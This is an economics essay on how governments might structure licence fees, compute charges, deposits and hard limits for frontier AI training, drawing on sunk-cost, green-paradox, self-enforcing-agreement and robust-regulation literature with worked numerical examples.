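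The figures also suggest how each schedule would fare if conditions abroad changed unexpectedly. Suppose that at the start of period three another country offers subsidies that raise earnings there from 6 to 8. A developer on the flat schedule would keep only 7 at home, so it leaves after paying 6 in total. On the rising schedule it leaves after paying 3. On the front-loaded schedule it still earns 10 at home, so it stays. It would leave if it could earn 11 abroad, but the government would already have collected the full 12.

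### When past payments do matter

Fees a developer has already paid don't affect its decision to stay or leave. The size of the entry fee still matters if the developer would have to pay it again to return, because leaving could then lead to a future payment. If leaving is final or returning is free, an entry fee that has already been paid has no effect on the decision.

Suppose the developer has paid 12 at entry for a licence that lapses if it leaves. In period two its earnings at home fall to 5, and they are equally likely to recover to 10 for the last two periods or stay at 5. If it stays at home in period two, it earns 5 and then an average of 16 over the last two periods (20 at home if earnings recover, 12 abroad if they don't), for a total of 21. If it could go abroad for one period and return free of charge, it would earn 22, so it would go. But if it had to pay another 12 to return,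 coming back would never be worthwhile, and leaving would earn it only 18. So it stays, even though it earns less in period two than it could abroad.

Economists call this reasoning real options theory, because it treats staying in an industry as a right to profit from a recovery. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) works out two trigger prices. A firm enters only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on its entry cost by some margin, and leaves only when the price has fallen well below its running costs. Between the two triggers, firms neither enter nor leave, and this gap is significant even when entry costs are small.

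O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, studied a large sample of public companies that closed or kept business units. Uncertainty made companies less likely to leave an industry, but only where entering and leaving it was expensive. The effect was strongest in industries that depend heavily on technology, where money spent on research is hard to recover. Frontier AI seems to fit that description even without a fee. A large entry fee would add to the effect if a developer couldn't sell its licence or use it to return later.

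The same gap is a disadvantage for the government at the start, because a developer that is unsure what frontier training will earn has good reason to delay paying a large fee it can't recover. Some developers will never pay it.

### What it costs to collect early

A front-loaded schedule shuts out developers that arrive late. With two periods left, being at home is worth 8 to a newcomer, so it won't pay the upfront fee of 12. The flat schedule would let it in, since it would pay 3 a period, or 6 in total. A government could charge late arrivals in proportion to the time remaining (6 in this case), but then it would have to decide how long a licence lasts, which is awkward in an industry that changes this fast.

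Developers that are short of cash have a similar problem. The one in the example earns 10 in the first period and owes a fee of 12, so it has to raise at least 2 elsewhere, or all 12 if the fee is due before it has sold anything. It would make a profit over the four periods, but a lender who doesn't know whether the model will work may refuse to advance the money. The government could accept instalments, as some governments did for radio spectrum, but it would then be lending to a developer that might leave.

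Impatience has the same effect as a lack of cash. If a developer discounts future earnings by more than about 23% a period, the 4 a period it gains by being at home is worth less than 12 today, so it turns down the front-loaded licence. It would accept the flat fee at any discount rate, because it gains in every period. A young company whose investors demand very high returns could easily be above 23%, while an established one with large profits is probably well below. Front-loading therefore favours established companies even if every company is charged the same fee.

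A front-loaded fee, like any licence fee, gives a developer no reason to train less once it has paid. If the government wants to reduce training as well as raise revenue, it needs another charge or a rule for the later years.

A front-loaded fee can tempt the government to charge twice. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, describe political risk in general as arising after investors have sunk their money. In the example, the developer has paid 12 and owes nothing more. If the government added a fee of 3 a period from period two, the developer would keep 7 a period, more than the 6 it would get by leaving, so it would stay. The government would collect 21 instead of 12.

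If the developer had expected the second charge of 3 a period, it would not have entered. It would have lost 2 in the first period and made 21 over the next three, for a total of 19, compared with 24 abroad. The most it would have paid to enter is 7. The second charge therefore works only once, on developers that believed the first announcement.

A government tempted in this way could gain much less under the flat schedule. At the start of period two, it could collect at most 3 more without driving the developer away, compared with 12 under the front-loaded schedule.

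### How an announced increase can bring training forward

So far the developer has chosen only whether to stay. It can also choose when to train, and a steeply rising fee schedule may lead it to train sooner. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn drew attention to this effect for oil.

The owner of an oil field can pump a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later, perhaps at a higher price. An owner who expects a tax on oil to rise has less reason to wait, and so pumps sooner. When all owners do this, the price of oil drops and people burn more of it in the near term. A tax that governments raise gradually, to give the economy time to adjust, may therefore speed up the warming they want to slow. Sinn (2008) called this the green paradox in *Public policies against global warming*.

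Sinn shows that a tax per unit doesn't change when a resource owner extracts if it grows at exactly the owner's discount rate, because it then costs the owner the same in today's money whenever it is paid. If the tax grows faster, the owner extracts earlier, and if it grows more slowly, the owner waits. For a developer that discounts at 10% a year, a compute fee of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP this year costs the same as $110,000 next year. An announced rise to $150,000 therefore gives the developer a reason to train now, and a rise to $105,000 gives it a mild reason to wait.

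By contrast, a constant-rate tax on profit does not change when resource owners produce, according to Sinn. If the government took a growing share of profits, they would produce sooner. Sinn also finds that owners who fear losing their property extract faster, because that fear acts like a higher discount rate. A developer that expects a second charge may therefore hurry even if the official schedule is flat.

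The main reply came from Edenhofer and Kalkuhl (2011), in *When do increasing carbon taxes accelerate global warming?*. They used nearly the same model but looked at taxes fixed in dollars per unit, and allowed for the possibility that a tax leaves some fuel in the ground permanently. A tax that starts low and rises faster than the discount rate makes warming worse, as Sinn said. If it starts high enough, it also reduces total extraction, so it can make warming either worse or better. They found that most carbon taxes recommended by climate models rise by about 3% a year or less, which is below the long-run return on private equity of around 6% to 7%. One estimate from the 1980s put the discount rates of oil-exporting countries above 25%.

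Hoel's *Is there a Green Paradox?* (2010) adds that a government can't commit itself to a tax rate in the distant future, so people have to guess at later rates. On reasonable assumptions about how they guess, a higher tax today reduces near-term emissions, and a high enough tax does so whatever people expect. This makes the opening rate of a compute fee more important than how steeply it rises later.

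Some evidence from the Waxman-Markey bill, a proposed cap on American emissions that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010, suggests that the paradox occurs but that its effect is modest. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* compares oil futures with a prediction market on the bill's chances. Oil prices fell when passage looked more likely, and the paper estimates that passage would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2% to 4%. Lemoine (2013), in *Green Expectations*, found that coal prices rose by $1.30 a ton when the Senate's effort unexpectedly collapsed, which is also consistent with the paradox. He also concluded that the bill would eventually have reduced total emissions.

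Unlike oil, training runs have no fixed stock, so a developer that trains this year can train again next year. A model also remains usable after training, whereas oil is gone once burned, so a developer could train an unusually large model before a fee increase and sell access to it for years. But a developer that waits can buy computing more cheaply. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

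The size of that last effect can be estimated from xAI's Grok 4 model. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million, or roughly $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a government charged $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, twenty times the price in the earlier illustration, a run of that size would cost $490 million in computing and $1 billion in fees. A year later, if computing prices had fallen in step with the chips, the computing would cost about $330 million. For a developer with a discount rate of 10% and no particular hurry, training now would be cheaper than waiting only if the fee rose above about $2.60, an increase of more than 30%. A developer already in a hurry would train now even without that increase.

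A moderate increase can avoid both early training and exit. If the fee in the four-period example rose by 20% a period, the payments would be about 2.2, 2.7, 3.2 and 3.9, still adding up to 12. The last payment would be less than the 4 that the developer gains by being at home, so the developer would stay to the end. If the fee rose by 25% a period, the last payment would be just over 4 and the developer would leave before paying it.

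### Refundable deposits

A government that wants a rising schedule can also create a moving cost itself, by taking a deposit at entry and returning it after the last period if the developer has paid every instalment. With the schedule of 1, 2, 3 and 6, a deposit of 3 has the same effect as the moving cost of 3 did. If the developer stays in period four, it pays 6, keeps 4 and gets its 3 back, for a total of 7. If it goes abroad, it earns 6 and loses the deposit, so it is better off staying. The deposit has to be larger than the 2 that the developer would otherwise gain by leaving.

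The first payment under this arrangement is 4, the opening fee plus the deposit, compared with 12 under the front-loaded schedule. Far fewer developers would lack the cash to pay it. Developers would lose the interest on the deposit unless the government paid it, as Bornstein and Bedi propose for their safety deposit. The government can't spend the deposit because it has to give it back.

Late entrants are still a problem. A developer that joined in period three would owe 3 and then 6, so it would make 11 by staying to the end and 12 by going abroad from the start. Without the deposit, it would have joined for one period. The government could restart the schedule for each developer, so that the newcomer paid 1 and then 2. It would then have to stop existing developers from setting up a new company every few years to pay the lowest fees again.

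A deposit can also secure other promises, such as following safety rules, but the refund terms need to be clear. It is easy to check whether a developer has paid all four instalments. It is much harder to establish that a model has no safety problems, and a government short of money could find a problem in any large model. If developers expect to lose the deposit whatever they do, they will treat it as another entry fee, and it will give them no reason to keep their promises. Having an independent trustee hold the deposit would help, as would letting a court decide disputes.

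### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Courts can't always protect a schedule, though, because a legislature can often change the law on which it rests. Economists have studied this problem mostly for companies that invest abroad. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) assumes that nobody can enforce the contract between an investor and the host country. The government might gain at first by seizing the investment, but it would lose everything it could have earned from the investor later. An agreement is self-enforcing if neither side would ever do better by breaking it.

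In the agreements that Thomas and Worrall derive, the company invests too little at first and more over time, and in some cases investment approaches the efficient level. The company's expected future returns decline over time. The government's rewards come late, which keeps it from ending the investment early.

This is an argument for rising fees, as the worked example can show. Suppose that the government could at any time seize a full period's earnings of 10 in place of the fee, after which the developer would leave for good, and that moving costs 3, so the developer would otherwise pay every instalment. At the start of period two, a government on the front-loaded schedule has no more fees to lose by seizing the 10. On the flat schedule it would give up 9 in fees, so it would still gain by seizing. On the rising schedule it would give up 11, so it would not seize the earnings.

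By period three, only 9 in payments remains on the rising schedule, and the government now gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Any schedule with a known last date has this weakness, because a government has little to lose near the end. Self-enforcing agreements work better when the relationship has no fixed end and breaking the agreement in one period puts the next period's revenue at risk.

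*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) showed that late rewards are a general feature of such relationships. In Ray's model, one side always honours the current agreement but may leave before the next one, while the other can break its word at any time. Every efficient agreement eventually reaches a phase that is as good as possible for the side that can break its word. If money can pass freely between the two sides, that side ends up with the whole gain from the relationship.

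Suppose a developer keeps its commitments but the government might not, and their plan leaves the developer some profit in later years. The developer could promise the government more of that profit. The government would then have more to lose by breaking its word today, so the developer could safely build a larger data centre now. If the original data centre was smaller than the efficient size, the extra output can repay the developer for the profit it gave up and still leave the government better off. The two can keep improving their plan in this way until the developer has no later profit left to promise.

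In one of Ray's examples, an employer who fears shirking pays workers less than they produce at first and more later, so that they have something to lose. In another, a lender who fears default starts with small loans. How long the early phase lasts depends on bargaining power. If the side that can break its word held all the power from the beginning, the final terms would apply from the first day.

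This is hard to apply to AI training because the government and the developer can both break their word. A government can raise the fee after the developer has built its data centres. A developer can accept cheap power or early access to government computing, and then train its next model abroad. If the government is less reliable, its revenue should come late, which means a rising schedule. If the developer is less reliable, its rewards should come late, so the fee should start high and fall, or the government should hold a deposit. The developer is at greater risk when it owns a lot of equipment it can't move, while the government is at greater risk when the developer rents computing by the month and can easily leave.

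Ray's end point would also be unstable in practice, because a developer with nothing more to gain from staying would accept the first slightly better offer from abroad. His model leaves this out because it contains no uncertainty. A fee schedule should leave the developer with a margin in every period, and the flat schedule's margin of 1 a period is small.

*Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008) adds another factor, how well the government could run the seized business itself. In Opp's model, investment is possible only if the government is a sufficiently worse producer than the company, and payments to the government may come early or late. A government could probably keep a data centre running, but it would find it much harder to keep the researchers who know how to train the next model. This gives frontier developers some protection that owners of oil wells lack.

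Most of the evidence on self-enforcing agreements concerns those oil wells. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, knew of no earlier empirical work on how such agreements develop over time. Their later paper (2026) examines what happened after the late 1960s, when the United States, Britain and France largely stopped using military force to protect their companies' contracts. In countries with weak institutions, companies from those three states then delayed production by two to four years, as companies from elsewhere already did. The delay cost about $1 billion a year in revenue per country, but governments received a larger share of what remained.

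Paltseva and colleagues claim only that these patterns are consistent with the theory. AI developers that distrust a government's schedule would presumably build more slowly in that country. The government would lose revenue, but if it wanted slower training it might not mind, unless the developers built faster somewhere else.

### A constant price can produce a rising bill

A compute fee can become a rising schedule even if the government never changes the price. At $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the fee for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is $1 billion. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a developer that keeps up will owe $5 billion the next year and $25 billion the year after. That is much steeper than the schedule of 1, 2, 3 and 6 that led the developer to leave in the worked example.

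In an update of 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year on average since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which used the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in this example, as the largest known run, although newer models may have used more.

There are reasons to expect slower growth in training compute. Part of the past increase came from longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would fall to about 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI also suggests that within a few years the top developers may use so much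 of the world's AI computing power that they can't expand much faster than chip production does. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. Even at that rate, the fee would grow more than sixfold in two years.

| Growth in the largest runs, per year | Size of run after two years | Fee at $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $6 billion |
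| 3.6 times | 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $13 billion |
| 4 times | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $16 billion |
| 5 times | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $25 billion |
| 6 times | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $36 billion |

These bills assume that the fee doesn't affect the size of the run, which can't be right for a fee this large. Grok 4's training took the equivalent of 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, at about $2 an hour. The fee would add about $4 an hour, tripling the price of training. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula for computing under a charge, with *k* equal to 1, that increase would shrink the run by a little over 40% and cut the first year's bill from $1 billion to somewhat under $600 million.

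The burden would also grow relative to the cost of training, because computing gets cheaper and the fee does not. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year while the amount of computation rises fivefold. At those rates, if a run costs $490 million today, its successor two years later would cost about $6 billion, and the fee would go from twice the cost of the computing to more than four times.

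Whether the developer leaves depends on how quickly its gains from training at home grow. Suppose those gains stay at $8 billion a year. The developer pays the fee when it is $1 billion and the next year when it is $5 billion, but when it reaches $25 billion the developer leaves or trains a much smaller model. If its gains also grew fivefold a year, it could keep paying. Revenue at the leading companies has grown quickly, but a legislature that sets a fixed price per FLOP is in effect assuming that revenue will keep pace with computation.

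A constant price has one advantage over an announced increase, because it gives the developer no reason to hurry its training. The fee per operation stays the same from year to year, so the bill rises only if the developer trains more. At any positive discount rate, paying the same fee later costs less in present value, so the developer has a slight reason to wait.

A government could slow the growth of the bill by cutting the fee per 10¹⁸ FLOP on a published schedule. Keeping the fee at about twice the cost of computing would mean cutting it by 30% a year, from $2 to $1.40 and then 98 cents, and the bill would still rise to about $12 billion after two years. Holding the bill at $1 billion would mean cutting the fee by 80% a year, to 40 cents and then 8 cents. By then computing would cost about 48 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the fee would add only a sixth to the cost of training and would do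 little to limit the size of a run.

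## Fee schedules when the danger of the technology is unknown

The examples so far assumed that the developer's costs and earnings are known, but nobody knows how dangerous a model will be before it exists. The developer will probably find out first, because it sees how the model behaves during training, and it may not share what it learns. The government has to set its fees before it knows how much harm they are supposed to prevent.

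Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, worked out which payment rule best protects a regulator when the danger of the technology is unknown. Their original answer was a single entry fee, no further charge up to a hard limit, and a ban beyond it. In later versions of the paper, they dropped the fee and kept the limit.

### A developer that learns in private

In the model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at first. A developer raises the level of the technology step by step and can't lower it, since people can't unlearn how to build something. For AI, the level could be the number of FLOP in the largest training runs. Each step helps society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad.

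The regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of the odds. As the level rises, the developer learns at least as much as the regulator does, but the regulator can't predict whether the developer will get, say, a clear warning, a vague reassurance or no information. The developer also minds a bad outcome less than the regulator does, for instance because other people would bear most of the damage.

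The regulator announces in advance what the developer will owe at each level. It compares two rules by identifying the kind of learning that would lead to the worst result under each, and prefers the rule whose worst result is less bad. Economists call the preferred rule robust.

In an invented example, the technology is good with probability 0.9. A developer that brings it to level *l* gains *l* if it is good and loses *e*ˡ − 1 if it is bad. That loss is 1.7 at level 1, 6.4 at level 2 and 19 at level 3. If the developer learns nothing along the way, going further raises its expected gain by 0.9 per unit and its expected loss at a rate of 0.1 × *e*ˡ. It stops when the two rates are equal, which happens when *e*ˡ reaches 9, at a level of ln 9, or about 2.20. A regulator for whom the loss is three times as large would stop at ln 3, about 1.10.

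### One fee at entry, then a hard limit

If the regulator counts the money it collects along with the benefits and harms, it should set the limit that maximises the sum of its own payoff and the developer's gain, because it can collect any extra gain through a higher entry fee. In the example, going further is worth 1.8 per unit to the two of them together and costs 0.4 × *e*ˡ, so the limit is ln 4.5, about 1.50. The entry fee equals the developer's entire expected gain from going that far, about 1.00. This arrangement combines a cap on training with a licence fee on an entirely front-loaded schedule.

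The proof first considers a developer that learns nothing. The developer won't pay more than it expects to gain, so no rule can give the regulator more than 1.31, of which 1.00 is the fee. The entry fee and the limit together give the regulator exactly 1.31. The developer enters because it breaks even, and it goes up to the limit because it owes nothing more for doing so.

Nothing the developer might learn can leave the regulator worse off than this on average. Any news bad enough to make the developer stop would also make the regulator want to stop, since the regulator minds the losses more. A developer that becomes more confident still has to stop at the limit of 1.50. If the developer discovers at level 0.5 that the technology is bad, it stops, and the regulator loses about 1.9 instead of the 10.5 it would have lost at the limit. If the developer were certain to make this discovery whenever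 the technology was bad, the regulator's expected payoff would rise to 2.16.

The argument depends on charging no fee between entry and the limit. If the developer could save money by stopping early, it might stop when the technology was still worth developing.

A regulator that doesn't know how much the developer stands to gain has to base the fee on the least profitable developer it considers possible. If a good technology might be worth only 0.8 per unit to the developer, the fee drops to 0.70 and the limit to 1.40. If the regulator itself learns as the technology develops, it should adjust the limit accordingly but keep the fee set at entry.

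### Why a charge on every unit can fail

A compute fee works differently because the developer pays more the further it goes. In the example, a charge of 0.6 a unit would make a developer that learns nothing stop at 1.10, where a regulator that ignores revenue wants it to stop. Once the developer learns something, the charge no longer makes it stop where that regulator wants. The table shows how sure the developer and the regulator would each have to be that the technology is good to want to go further, if they expected to learn nothing more.

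| Level reached | Developer, no charge | Developer, charge of 0.6 a unit | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| 1.10 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

Below level 1.10, the charge makes the developer too cautious. At level 0.5, for example, a developer that is 84% sure the technology is safe stops, although the regulator would like it to continue. Above level 1.10, the developer is too bold. The gap between their preferences is narrow, but the stakes grow quickly with the level, and at level 4 the regulator loses 161 if the technology is dangerous.

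Suppose that a bad technology tends to produce a warning sooner or later. In the worst case, each step without a warning makes the developer slightly more confident that the technology is safe, and this is just enough to justify the next step. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism.

With no charge, a weakly optimistic developer expects to break even on every step past 2.20. The regulator expects a loss, which grows by 1.8 for each extra unit the technology could still advance. The charge of 0.6 reduces that growth to at most 0.18 per unit, but the total expected loss still has no upper limit.

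In this example the revenue would more than make up for the loss, if the regulator counted it, but that isn't always so. Suppose that at level *l* the developer gains *l* if the technology is good and loses *l* if it is bad, and that everyone else loses a further *l*² if it is bad. Under a charge of 0.2 per unit, the developer goes ahead if it is more than 60% sure the technology is good, and then has no reason to stop. A regulator with the same information, and so 61% sure, for example, would stop at a level of about 0.28. If the developer goes on to level 10, the regulator expects a loss of about 37 and has collected 2 in revenue. A higher charge only raises how sure the developer must be before this happens.

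Koh and Sanguanmoo prove more generally that if the regulator knows neither what the developer will learn nor how much risk it will accept, any rule without a hard limit can lead to losses of any size. This holds when the harm from a bad technology eventually outgrows the benefit from a good one. They think weak optimism is a realistic danger for technologies whose harms are rare and severe, such as engineered viruses or advanced AI, because years without a disaster look like evidence of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that gradual release makes AI safer because developers learn from experience, but Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that learning a little can lead to worse results than learning nothing.

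A high enough charge can set the limit instead of a legal ban. In the first example, the developer can never gain more than 1 a unit, even if it is certain that the technology is good, so a charge above 1 a unit from level 1.10 onwards would stop the developer as well as a ban would. A graduated rate that climbs steeply enough can also prevent unlimited losses. But the regulator has to know roughly how much further training could be worth to the developer, and for frontier AI that sum may be enormous.

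### Prices or quantities

Economists have debated whether to use a charge or a limit since Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Weitzman remarked that the average economist vaguely prefers to control things through prices, while most other people lean towards regulating quantities directly. He showed that either can be better when the regulator has to act before it knows what the activity is worth to the firm, depending on whether, as the activity increases, the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the firm's gain from it falls.

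Suppose that after *q* units of training, the next unit is worth 10 − *q* to the developer and does 4*q* of harm. The best amount is 2 units, which the regulator can achieve with either a limit of 2 units or a fee of 8 per unit. Now suppose training is worth 2 more per unit than the regulator thought. The best amount is then 2.4 units. The developer trains 2 units under the limit, which is close, but 4 under the fee.

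If the harm is only a quarter of *q*, the regulator plans for 8 units and sets a fee of 2. After the same surprise, the right amount is 9.6 units. The developer trains 10 units under the fee but only 8 under the limit. The fee is better in this case because the extra training does little harm.

By this reasoning, a compute fee suits harms that grow steadily with the amount of training, such as pollution from the electricity it uses. A permit cap or a hard limit is better if the danger rises sharply beyond some level of capability. A government concerned about both could combine a low compute fee with a high limit, though in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model even a low fee would sometimes stop a developer too early.

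Weitzman's regulator acts once and cares about its average error. Koh and Sanguanmoo give theirs far more freedom by letting it change the charge at every level, but they judge it by its worst case, which favours limits more strongly. Guarding against the worst case sacrifices benefits when the worst case doesn't happen. For example, if a developer discovers for certain that the technology is good, a regulator that knew this would want the developer to continue indefinitely. But the regulator can't tell this developer from one that has become only slightly more confident, so it stops both at the limit.

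Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think the worst case is often a good guide to policy, but they defend using it for new technologies because the worst case there is plausible and very bad. A regulator that knew exactly how developers learn could sometimes do better with a tax whose rate varied with the level, but the right rates depend heavily on that knowledge, and it is hard to see where a regulator of frontier AI would get it.

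### Why the entry fee disappears

In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave revenue out of the regulator's payoff, because the government might hand the money back or the "tax" might take another form, such as a long approval process. The regulator then no longer profits from making the licence more valuable, so the limit in the example falls from 1.50 to 1.10. The entry fee no longer has a purpose, but it does no harm as long as the developer is willing to pay it.

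The revision also identifies every other rule that does equally well in the worst case when the regulator knows neither what the developer will learn nor how much risk it will accept. All of them have the same hard limit, and none charges the developer more for reaching it than for stopping short. This excludes a compute fee below the limit but allows a reward for going further. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that charging nothing is usually better than offering such a reward, because a developer working towards a reward gives less attention to bad news.

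Koh and Sanguanmoo compare a limit without charges to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies can test new products under lighter rules but on a restricted scale. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed one for financial technology in 2015, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had some version. The comparison gives the theory limited practical support. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, found little empirical evidence that sandboxes are good policy. The available studies suggest that participating companies benefit, but don't show whether anyone else does. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British scheme helped new firms raise 15% more capital, which is also a benefit to participants.

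Leaving out revenue also makes it easier for the regulator to keep its word. In the original example, as under any front-loaded schedule, the government would be tempted to charge the developer again once the developer had paid to enter. It would also want to tighten the limit from 1.50 to 1.10, because it chose 1.50 only to make the licence worth more, and 1.10 is its best limit once it has the money. The developer would then have paid 1.00 for a licence worth 0.79.

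Without the fee, the regulator has no reason to change course. If the developer stops early, the regulator can infer that it too would have wanted to stop, so it gains nothing by offering easier terms. A developer therefore can't win concessions by pretending to lose interest. If the developer reaches the limit and asks to continue, it may be only weakly optimistic, which is why the limit was set.

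A finance ministry would see this differently because it does care about revenue. If the ministry could set the fee, or if the agency that sets the limit depended on the income, there would again be a temptation to choose the fee or the limit to raise money.

### When waiting also brings information

In the first model, the developer learns only by developing the technology further. In practice, people also learn while development is paused, because researchers can keep testing existing models and some side effects take years to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In its model, the developer chooses a level of technology for each period, and that level brings benefits or does harm in every period from then on.

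The rule that does best in the worst case is now a limit for each date. The developer pays no fee below the limit and may not go above it. The regulator announces how it will set the limits, then raises the limit or keeps it the same as evidence comes in. It never lowers the limit, because it can't undo what the developer has already built.

In the example where the loss is three times as large for the regulator, suppose that the technology can go no further than level 5, that there are two years, and that discounting is small enough to ignore. If nobody learns anything new, the limit is 1.10 in both years. If outside researchers will establish by the end of the first year whether the technology is good, the limit for the first year drops to about 0.41, because a mistake in that year would do harm in both years, while caution would give up only one year's benefits. In the second year, the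 limit rises to 5 if the technology is good and stays at 0.41 if it is bad.

The result changes if the researchers need a more advanced model to study. Suppose they can settle the question only if the developer has reached level 0.8. The regulator should then allow 0.8 in the first year instead of 0.41, because the researchers would learn nothing from a year at 0.41.

Two earlier papers reach different conclusions about early restrictions largely because of this point. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the dangers as time passes. They conclude that it should adopt a new technology slowly at first, then faster as it becomes more confident that no disaster is coming. If the potential damage grows along with the productivity gains, a more promising technology calls for slower adoption. A fee designed to produce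 this pattern would start high and fall with each year without serious harm.

Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), assumes that people discover harms mostly by using the technology. Delaying adoption then postpones the discovery of harms as well as the benefits, which generally favours faster adoption. The argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology when something goes wrong. A fee based on this argument would start low and rise if harms appeared.

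Frontier training has some of both. A developer often can't know what a model of a new size will do until it has trained one, as in Gans's account. But testing the model and building defences then take time, which a pause before the next larger model provides. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that it has published for anyone to download. That suggests a higher fee or a longer delay for publishing a model than for training one.

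Both papers also assume that the developer knows no more than the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo drop that assumption, which is why they arrive at a speed limit, while the other two papers leave more room for taxes. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the speed limit remains the best rule if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. The AI Futures Project's nine-month delay is a kind of speed limit, but it lets companies proceed on a timetable whether or not the evidence is reassuring.

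If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, a speed limit without charges is the only time-consistent rule among those that do best when the regulator is unsure of both the developer's learning and its attitude to risk. Under all the others, the regulator rewards a developer for moving closer to the limit. When the time came, the regulator would prefer to cancel the reward, because without it the developer would stop sooner if it saw signs of danger.

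### Billing for the harm afterwards

A regulator would not have to set fees in advance if it could make the developer pay for actual damage. In the example, a bad technology costs the regulator 2(*e*ˡ − 1) more than it costs the developer. If the developer had to pay that amount whenever the technology turned out to be bad, it would want what the regulator wants and would make good use of everything it learned. Gans has proposed this kind of liability for AI.

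But a company can't pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example has assets of 10, liability works up to a level of about 1.79, and beyond that, further damage to other people doesn't increase what the developer pays. A deposit at entry has the same limitation, but it ensures that the money is available. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a court can assess the harm only after the technology has advanced far enough to cause it, which is what the regulator was trying to prevent.

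### One developer with nowhere else to go

The regulator in these models still has to start from an estimate of the danger, and the limit depends heavily on that estimate. In the example, the limit is 3.50 if the chance that the technology is bad is 1%, 1.10 if the chance is 10%, and zero if it is 25% or more. In a survey that Koh and Sanguanmoo cite, experts and forecasters disagreed about the extreme risks of AI by a factor of about 100, even leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule protects the regulator against surprises in what the developer learns, but not against a wrong initial estimate.

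The regulator also has to measure the level correctly. A fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it to hold capability at the same level. The result that limits only rise or hold applies to capability, and a limit written in FLOP may still have to fall every year. Developers would probably see that as a broken promise unless the law explained it in advance.

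The models include only one developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent a race as a single developer with a greater appetite for risk, which leaves out how rivals respond to each other.

Relocation weakens the results more. *Robust Technology Regulation* assumes that a developer that refuses the regulator's terms builds nothing and so does no harm. Suppose instead that the developer in the example can move abroad and train without restrictions. If it expects to learn nothing, it will go to level 2.20 there and gain 1.18, less the cost of moving. At home, with a limit of 1.10 and no fee, it gains 0.79, so it leaves if moving costs less than 0.39. If it leaves and the technology's effects cross borders, the regulator expects a loss of 0.42 instead of a payoff of 0.39.

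The regulator can respond by loosening the limit. If moving costs 0.3, a limit of 1.26 is enough to keep the developer at home, and the regulator gives up only about 0.01. It also can't charge much for entry. Even with the looser limit of 1.50, it could collect at most 0.13, compared with 1.00 when the developer had nowhere else to go.

A developer is harder to keep in the country if it expects to learn early on whether the technology is good. Suppose a good technology can reach level 5. Abroad, the developer could go to level 5 if the technology turned out to be good and drop the project if it didn't, for an expected gain of 4.5. At home, with a limit of 1.26, its expected gain with the same information would be only about 1.13. The developer would leave unless moving cost it about 3.4 or more. A regulator that can't observe what the developer expects to learn wouldn't know how far to loosen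 the limit to keep it.

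## Fees when several developers are racing

The models in the last section had one developer, but frontier companies compete. Each fears that a rival will reach the next level first and take the customers, so it may hurry even when it thinks the risk is too high. A fee therefore affects a developer through both its own costs and its rivals' behaviour. If one developer leaves because of the fee, the others have a better chance of coming first but also one fewer rival to fear, so they may speed up or slow down. Their reasons to stay in the scheme also change.

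### Racing at a loss

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) starts from a race model by the economist Tan in which developers compete even when they expect to lose money. Suppose deploying a powerful model costs 10 and the model is safe with probability 0.8. If it is safe, the first developer to deploy gets three quarters of the model's value and the follower gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each developer loses 100.

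If the model is worth 30, the first developer expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 14. Both would be better off if nobody deployed. But a developer that expects its rival to deploy would rather lose 12 than 14, so it tries to be first. With these numbers, this race happens whenever the model is worth between 25 and 50. A bigger disaster wouldn't raise the lower limit of 25, because both developers suffer it whoever deploys first.

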